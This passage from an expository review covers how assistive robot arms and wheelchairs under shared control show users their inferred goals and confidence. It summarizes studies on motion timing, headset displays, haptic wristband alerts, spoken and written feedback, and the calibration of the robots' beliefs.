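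The last task gives better evidence of learning. The robot expected small left and right joystick movements if the user wanted a drawer opened, and larger ones if the user wanted the soup can. Few people would guess this, and users who had the exaggerating robot made the expected movements significantly more often than either of the other groups.

Eight of the nine people who worked with the exaggerating robot adapted within one or two interactions. The ninth never adapted, was often confused when the robot changed the arm's path, and pushed the other way to cancel its guidance. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest adding written instructions to explain why the robot intervenes. The user needs this explanation because the same sideways movement could mean either that the robot has inferred that she wants the tissue or that she should push further to the right.

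### Timing and hesitation as signs of confidence

The direction of an arm's movement can show a goal, and the timing of the movement may show how sure the robot is. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept a robot arm's path the same and changed only its speed and pauses. The arm carried a cup from a table to where a person could take it.

In an exploratory study, 61 online participants each saw eight of 20 timings and described the robot in their own words, many using words such as "careful", "hesitant" or "deliberate". The researchers then asked 40 people to rate four timings. Pauses made the robot seem significantly less confident and less competent. Higher speed made it seem significantly more confident, though the effect was smaller. In another experiment with 40 people, more changes of speed made the robot seem less confident, but a robot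 that started fast and slowed down towards the end made a good impression.

Zhou and colleagues explain these judgements with a model in which the observer expects an uncertain robot to take time to look around. The robot starts with a certain precision τ₀, which is high when it is confident, and gathers more information as it moves:

final precision = τ₀ + Σ (time spent) · τ_obs / (1 + r · speed)

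Here τ_obs is the precision the robot gains per unit of time while standing still, and r sets how quickly this gain falls as it speeds up. The observer expects the robot to balance a short journey against high final precision. A robot that starts out confident has little to gain from slowing down, so a pause suggests it was unsure.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the average ratings for eight timings. The researchers chose three parameters to fit these same ratings, but when they fitted the model to random ratings, the average correlation was only 0.3. People also thought the cup was heavier when the arm moved slowly. If a robot arm slows down while carrying a user's coffee, she may therefore think the cup's weight is the reason.

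The confidence in that study was a general impression of the robot. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It’s Not What You Do, It’s How You Do It*, linked timing to a robot's confidence about what a person wanted. Their robot picked up puzzle pieces in response to spoken requests. It moved faster when it was surer which piece the speaker meant, and before acting it waited above the piece for

waiting time = 3 seconds · (1 − confidence)

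The robot waited 0.3 seconds when its confidence was 0.9 and 1.5 seconds when its confidence was 0.5. The wait also gave the speaker time to correct the robot. A comparison version always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds.

Twelve people watched videos of both versions and rated the robot's confidence after it placed each piece. The researchers excluded one person for not following the instructions. The ratings correlated with the robot's calculated confidence at 0.73 when its timing depended on that confidence, and at 0.40 when it did not. This is the most direct evidence that timing can convey a robot's confidence about a person's goal. But it rests on 11 people and eight clips of each version, and Hough and Schlangen treated the 88 ratings of each version as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

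More recent work has tried to separate kinds of uncertainty. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed 55 online participants four animations of an arm approaching an object, one designed to look confident, one curious, one hesitant and one fearful. The confident arm moved directly and paused once, while the hesitant arm paused five times and drew back slowly three times.

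Participants chose the intended label most often for every animation. Forty-seven people recognised confidence and 34 recognised hesitance, but 14 took the hesitant arm to be fearful. In paired comparisons, 46 people found the arm with the shorter pause more confident and two chose the one with the longer pause. Because participants saw all four animations together and the intended labels were among the options, some could have answered by elimination. Bector and colleagues also set the movements by hand, and their model doesn't yet calculate them from a robot's actual uncertainty.

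A robot would need to show different degrees of hesitation to signal how confident it is. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 dancers guiding a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The 66 recordings could train a robot to hesitate by an adjustable amount, although the researchers have not yet tested whether viewers can tell the levels apart. They caution that people may read a pause as uncertainty in one setting and as a malfunction in another.

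The people who judged timing in these studies were watching the robot, not steering it. In shared control, the user's input also changes the arm's speed. Suppose she pushes at full speed towards the tissue, and the robot, which has a 0.4 share of control, halves its own speed to show that it is unsure. The arm slows to 80 per cent of full speed, exactly as it would if the robot were certain and she had pushed a third less hard. A full stop would be clearer, but the robot can't stop the arm by pausing its own command while she is still pushing. If it draws back to show doubt, it also undoes some of the distance she has steered.

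## Showing the belief by display, touch, light or speech

A robot arm moves the same way when it assigns equal probability to the cup and the tissue as when it assigns 100 per cent to the pen between them. A screen can distinguish the two cases by marking the cup and the tissue with 50 per cent each, or the pen with 100 per cent.

A display can show every object the robot is still considering and how probable each one is. It can also draw the path ahead, including a detour around a joint limit that the user could not have foreseen. An alert can prompt her to help before the robot has to choose between two goals. Because arbitration doesn't blend these signals with her command, she can tell that they came from the robot. She still has to notice and understand them while she steers.

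### Showing the goal or the path as well

Brooks and Szafir tested how much a user needs to see before she cedes control to the robot. They divided 27 participants into three groups. One saw no display, one saw a virtual sphere around the inferred goal, and the third saw the sphere plus images of the gripper at the points it would pass through on its way to the grasp. Every participant used three levels of assistance, with the robot's share of control set at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99.

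| Measure | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path without user input | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 63 | 65 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path gave no input for a significantly larger share of the movement than people with no display (p = 0.010), and found the robot significantly more predictable (p = 0.031). Showing the sphere alone did not significantly change either measure. Usability ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups.

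Brooks and Szafir compared each display only with no display, so their study doesn't establish that the path display was better than the goal display. An even split would have put only nine people in each group, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from the sphere. The images of the gripper led to the object, showing the goal as well as the path, so the study leaves open what would happen if people saw only the path.

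Still, knowing the goal might not be enough. The release rule treated the robot as either right or wrong about what the user wants. A user who sees a sphere around the tissue knows that the robot is right, but may doubt that it will pick the tissue up cleanly. If she gives it an 80 per cent chance and needs 90 per cent to let go, she keeps steering. Seeing the planned path might raise her estimate to 95 per cent, and she would then let go.

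People in this study had a reason for such doubts, because the robot could grasp each object in several ways and the sphere did not show which grasp the robot would use.

Letting go could also slow the arm, because the robot's share of control was fixed. At the lowest level of assistance, the arm moved at a quarter of the robot's commanded speed when the user gave no input. A user in a hurry would therefore have kept steering, however well she understood the robot.

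### Deciding when to alert the user

A headset display is little help to someone looking elsewhere, so Mullen and colleagues combined one with a wristband that could squeeze the wearer's wrist and vibrate at six points around it.

The headset drew a path from the gripper to each candidate goal as a row of spheres, with arrows to show how the gripper would turn. A path was transparent when the probability of its goal was close to zero, and changed from dull grey to bright orange as the probability rose. At the start of the coffee cup task, the user would therefore see eight equally faint paths to the shelves. As she steered, some would brighten and others would disappear.

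The wristband alerted her when the robot reached what Mullen and colleagues call a critical state, where the action it would take could turn out to be a costly mistake. With the costs used earlier for hindsight optimization, their measure is

C(x) = Σ b(g) · (Q(x, a_r, g) − Q(x, a_g, g))

Here a_r is the robot's assistive action and a_g is the best action for goal g. The difference in brackets is the loss from taking the compromise action a_r if the user's goal is g. The software sums these losses, weighted by the belief, and sends an alert when the total exceeds a threshold.

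Suppose the cup at (−1, 4) and the tissue at (1, 4) are equally probable, the cost is squared distance and the gripper moves one unit at a time. At (0, 0), C is only 0.25 because the robot moves straight ahead, which is nearly as good as heading for either object. C rises to 0.47 at (0, 2) and 0.83 at (0, 3) as the best actions for the two goals diverge. With a threshold of 0.5, the alert would come just after the halfway point. If the robot were at (0, 3) and 90 per cent sure that the goal was the tissue, C would be 0.27 and there would be no alert.

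The wristband could prompt the user to move the arm up or down by vibrating at the top and bottom of her wrist, or left or right by vibrating at the sides. It could also vibrate all the way around. To choose a prompt, the software calculates the mutual information between the user's response to each one and her goal, which is how much it expects the response to reduce its uncertainty about the goal. It picks the prompt with the highest value.

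At the start of the example, the two goals are equally likely, so the robot's uncertainty is one bit. Asking the user to push forwards or backwards would give it no information, because she would answer the same way for either goal. With the user model from the earlier examples and β at 5, asking her to push left or right would give it about 0.58 bits. The calculation resembles the one Gopinath and Argall used to choose a joystick mode, but here the robot asks for an informative command instead of changing what the joystick does.

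### What the wristband added

Mullen and colleagues tested the system with ten people, who steered a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. At the same time, they played a computer game in which they scored points by keeping the mouse on a moving target. The screen was at a right angle to the robot, so they could not watch both at once.

Each person did four tasks. Besides putting away the coffee cup and steering the strawberry around an obstacle, they twice guided a bottle of glue to a shelf. In one of the glue tasks, the robot lost what it had inferred halfway through and needed more guidance. Each person did all four tasks with each kind of feedback:

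- the headset display alone
- the wristband alone
- the headset and the wristband together
- the robot's belief and written alerts on the same screen as the game

The researchers expected people to spend less time steering with the headset, because it would show them when the robot had understood. Over all four tasks, people did not spend significantly less time steering with the headset than with the screen (p = 0.55) or the wristband (p = 0.93). They spent significantly less time with the headset and wristband together than with any of the three devices alone (p < 0.01).

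The wristband also freed people's attention. They scored significantly higher in the game with it, whether or not they also had the headset display (p < 0.01). Written alerts did not have this effect, although they appeared on the same screen as the game.

The combination therefore seems to have worked because the wristband signaled when to look and the headset showed what the robot had inferred. But every condition included some feedback, so the study can't show whether the headset display was better than no feedback.

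People also taught the robot most efficiently with the combination, but this measure overlaps with steering time because it divides the final probability of the user's goal by the seconds spent steering. Someone who gave up at 60 per cent after five seconds would score 0.12, higher than the 0.09 for someone who reached 90 per cent in ten, even though the robot's estimate of the goal would be less certain.

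Several participants disliked wearing the headset for long periods, which may have hurt its results. Since the screen did roughly as well as the headset, Mullen and colleagues suggest that a screen with a wristband might work as well as their full system, as long as the user can see the screen while steering.

Participants responded whenever the wristband prompted them, but the experiment was short and had only ten participants. Someone who used the arm all day might start ignoring the vibrations, particularly if the robot would usually have been right without her help. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts, but later ones. With a threshold of 0.8 in the example, the gripper would be nearly three quarters of the way to the objects before the user felt anything.

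### Explaining a wheelchair's corrections

A wheelchair that steers around obstacles doesn't have to infer its driver's goal, but she may still wonder why it hasn't gone where she pointed the joystick. In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris (2018) used a headset to show drivers what the chair was doing. A grey path on the floor showed where the driver's current command would take her, and green circles marked the obstacles in the way. Two arrows floated in front of her, a green one for her command and a red one for the command the chair carried out. A display above her normal line of sight worked like a rear-view mirror.

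Sixteen able-bodied people drove a course of doorways, turns and narrow passages four times. All of them wore the headset, but only half saw the display, which the researchers switched off for the last round. The group with the display was slower in every round, including the last, so the people in that group may simply have been slower drivers.

Drivers rated the rear-view display 4.1 out of 5 and turned their heads less with it while reversing. They rated the arrows 3.1, and the path and the obstacle markers 2.4 each. The headset showed images only in an area about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high, and some people rarely noticed the markings on the floor.

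The display also affected where people faced. People without it had their heads pointed towards the places where the obstacle markers would have been for a median of 78 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people with it, whose heads pointed at the arrows and the rear-view display for 48 per cent. This is an example of the split attention that Liu and colleagues give as a reason to avoid displays, although head direction is only a rough guide to what people were looking at.

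The arrows showed the driver's command separately from the chair's correction. The user of an assistive arm can't tell the two apart by watching the arm move. Yet many drivers misunderstood the arrows, and some asked whether they were supposed to make their own arrow match the red one. The researchers had explained what each arrow stood for but not how to use it.

Zolotas and Demiris (2020) found a clearer benefit in a later study, *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*. They added eye tracking to the headset and reported that the explanations helped drivers recover faster when the chair did not behave as they expected. Recovery time may be a better test of an explanation than course completion time, because a driver has little need for an explanation while the chair is following her commands.

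### Stating the inference in pictures or words

Belsare and colleagues compared pictures with speech, and short messages with detailed ones, without changing how the robot inferred goals or helped. Their 25 participants used a games controller to steer a seven-jointed arm. In one task they put groceries on two shelves, and in the other they picked three pieces of recycling from a cluttered table and put them into the right bins. They did both tasks with direct control, with assistance but no feedback, and with assistance plus each of four kinds of feedback:

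- a box around the inferred goal on a tablet
- boxes around all the candidates, with names, percentages and colours from red to green
- a voice that named the inferred goal when it changed
- a voice that read out the percentage for every candidate above 40 per cent

With any of the four kinds of feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the user's significantly more of the time than with no feedback. The four did not differ significantly from each other, so people did not seem to need the full belief to steer the robot to the right inference.

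One likely reason is that the user already knows what she wants. When a box appears around the tissue, she can see that the robot is right without knowing whether its confidence is 60 or 90 per cent. This robot also helped only with its inferred goal, so the probabilities of the other goals did not affect its direction. Seeing those probabilities would be more useful with a robot that averages over its candidate goals, because it might be about to stop between two of them.

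People's preferences depended more on the task:

| Favourite version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the inferred goal | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and percentages for all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Voice naming the inferred goal | 12% | 16% |
| Voice reading out percentages | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Direct control | 4% | 8% |

Most people liked seeing the percentages in the simpler shelving task, but in the sorting task, where the table was cluttered, one participant reported not looking at them. The single box raised the average trust rating in the sorting task from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, the only significant increase in trust in either task.

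Participants said pictures helped them understand the robot's plan more than speech did (p = 0.001). They could glance at the tablet when they needed it, but they had to listen to a spoken message as it came. The voice that read out percentages was especially distracting when the robot kept changing its inference. A few people preferred the voice that named only the goal, because it let them keep their eyes on the arm.

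The robot spoke a percentage only for candidates that scored above 40 per cent, so if the scores add up to 100, it could name no more than two. If it gave the cup, the pen and the tissue a third each, it would say nothing, although this is when it would most need the user's help.

### Body motion, lights, speech and text

The clearest comparison of a robot's movement with explicit signals comes from a study outside shared control. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 online participants short videos of a four-legged robot that was about to do something, such as turn or let a pedestrian cross. Each participant watched ten of the 78 videos and chose from six answers what the robot would do next.

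With no signal, people were right about 14 per cent of the time, roughly the same as random guessing. They were right about 44 per cent of the time when the robot showed its intention by leaning, crouching or moving a limb, 58 per cent when it used lights, 82 per cent when it spoke and 88 per cent when it displayed text. All of these signals were significantly better than none.

The comparison favoured text. The sign might read "turning left" when one of the answers was "turn left", so some questions mainly tested whether people could read it. The video also showed the sign enlarged, and the researchers had not optimized the robot's movements to be legible. They note that online videos may overstate how well explicit signals work in person.

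Body movement made people more accurate but less confident. Their confidence averaged about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7 with no signal and more than 5.5 with speech or text. A user might therefore guess correctly that an assistive arm has understood her but still keep hold of the joystick. Differences in trust were not significant.

Cohen and colleagues think the channels suit different situations. Words are the most precise, but people have to know the language and be able to hear the speech over any noise or see the text. Body movement needs no extra equipment and is visible from many angles. Combining signals did not make people more accurate than text or speech alone.

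Contradictory signals did less harm than the researchers had expected, but confidence dropped more when the robot's body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals conflicted. An assistive arm's movement could contradict its display by accident. If the arm has to go around the left end of a row of bottles to reach the tissue, it will seem to be heading for the cup while the display marks the tissue.

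### Asking the user in words

The voice in the study by Belsare and colleagues stated the robot's inference but did not ask whether it was right. A robot could also ask "Do you want the tissue?" and treat the reply as evidence. In the earlier example, the robot was 99 per cent sure that the user wanted the cup, and the user needed about six pushes to bring it back to even odds. A single spoken "no" could do the same if the software gave it enough weight.

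But each question interrupts her, and some goals, such as an exact spot on a shelf, are hard to put into words. The critical-state rule could limit how often the robot asks, since it doesn't need an answer while the same movement serves both goals.

### When the display shows a bad estimate

A display can report the robot's belief accurately even when the belief is a poor guide to what the user wants. The robot's beliefs are well calibrated if the goals it assigns a probability of 90 per cent turn out to be right about 90 per cent of the time. Calibration depends on the model of the user. In the earlier example, after one step towards the tissue, the probability that the user wanted it was 68 per cent with β at 5 and 95 per cent with β at 20. If a β of 5 describes the user's steering correctly, a robot that assumes 20 will display 95 per cent and be wrong in nearly a third of cases.

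The user can recognise each of these mistakes because she knows her own goal. After several, though, she may stop taking the percentages seriously.

A missing goal causes a worse problem. In the earlier example, where the spoon is not a candidate, the user's first step towards it would make the display show 85 per cent for the tissue, and a second would raise that to about 99. She can see that the robot is wrong, but each attempt to correct it increases its confidence in the tissue. She may conclude that she is steering badly, because the display doesn't show that the spoon isn't an option.

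*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a robot that could detect when a user's goal is not among its candidates. The robot compares the candidates with each other and also estimates how well each one explains the user's commands. If none explains them well, the robot changes its share of control and can learn a new goal. A display could use the same estimate to show that the robot may not know what the user wants. But according to the paper, a user with very unsteady control who is aiming for a known goal may look like someone with a new one. This matters for people with motor impairments. The researchers tested the method only in a simulator.

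Alerts have the same weakness, because the robot uses its own belief to decide when to ask for help. In the earlier example, C was 0.83 at (0, 3) when the cup and the tissue were equally likely. If the robot gives the cup a probability of 99 per cent, C falls to 0.03 and the wristband stays still, even if the user wants the tissue. When the robot is confident and wrong, the user has to notice the mistake herself. A display that is always visible gives her a chance to do so if she looks at it.

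### Explicit signals compared with legible assistance

Brooks and Szafir (2020) displayed a sphere around the inferred goal and found no measurable effect on whether participants let go of the controls. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, people steered significantly less when the arm's movement revealed the same information. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

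Liu and colleagues placed the two objects so close together that the arm's ordinary motion hardly showed which one it was heading for. Brooks and Szafir spread four objects out on a table, so people could often have worked out the goal from the movement, and the sphere may have added little. The sphere also appeared only after a goal's probability had reached 50 per cent, by which time the movement may already have made the goal clear.

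The tasks also differed. Liu and colleagues' participants only had to reach an object. Brooks and Szafir's had to grasp one, so they had more reason to worry about how the arm would get there. When people let go, Liu and colleagues' arm took over at full speed, but Brooks and Szafir's slowed down at the two lower levels of assistance.

Liu and colleagues' arm moved assertively, which may also explain some of the reduction in steering. A sphere does not change the robot's movement, so any effect must come from what the user learns or from being distracted by the display.

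Finally, the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues recorded the average size of the user's input, while Brooks and Szafir recorded the share of the movement with no input. Someone who pushed gently throughout would do well on the first measure but score zero on the second. Liu and colleagues also tested every participant with and without legible motion, which makes a difference easier to detect than in a comparison of three small groups.

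The 2026 results of Belsare and colleagues fit with both findings. Showing the goal helped people steer the robot to the right inference, but the researchers did not measure how often people let go. Hoegerman and colleagues found that people gave less input when they could see percentages for all the goals, but did not test a display of the inferred goal alone.

None of these experiments compared legible assistance with a display on the same arm. Legible motion needs no headset, tablet or wristband, and the user can see it while she watches the gripper, but it made the reaches of Liu and colleagues' arm 12 per cent longer. A display lets the arm take the efficient path and can also prevent misunderstandings. For example, when the arm swings right to show that it has inferred the tissue and not the cup, the user may think it is going for the spoon. A box around the tissue would correct her.
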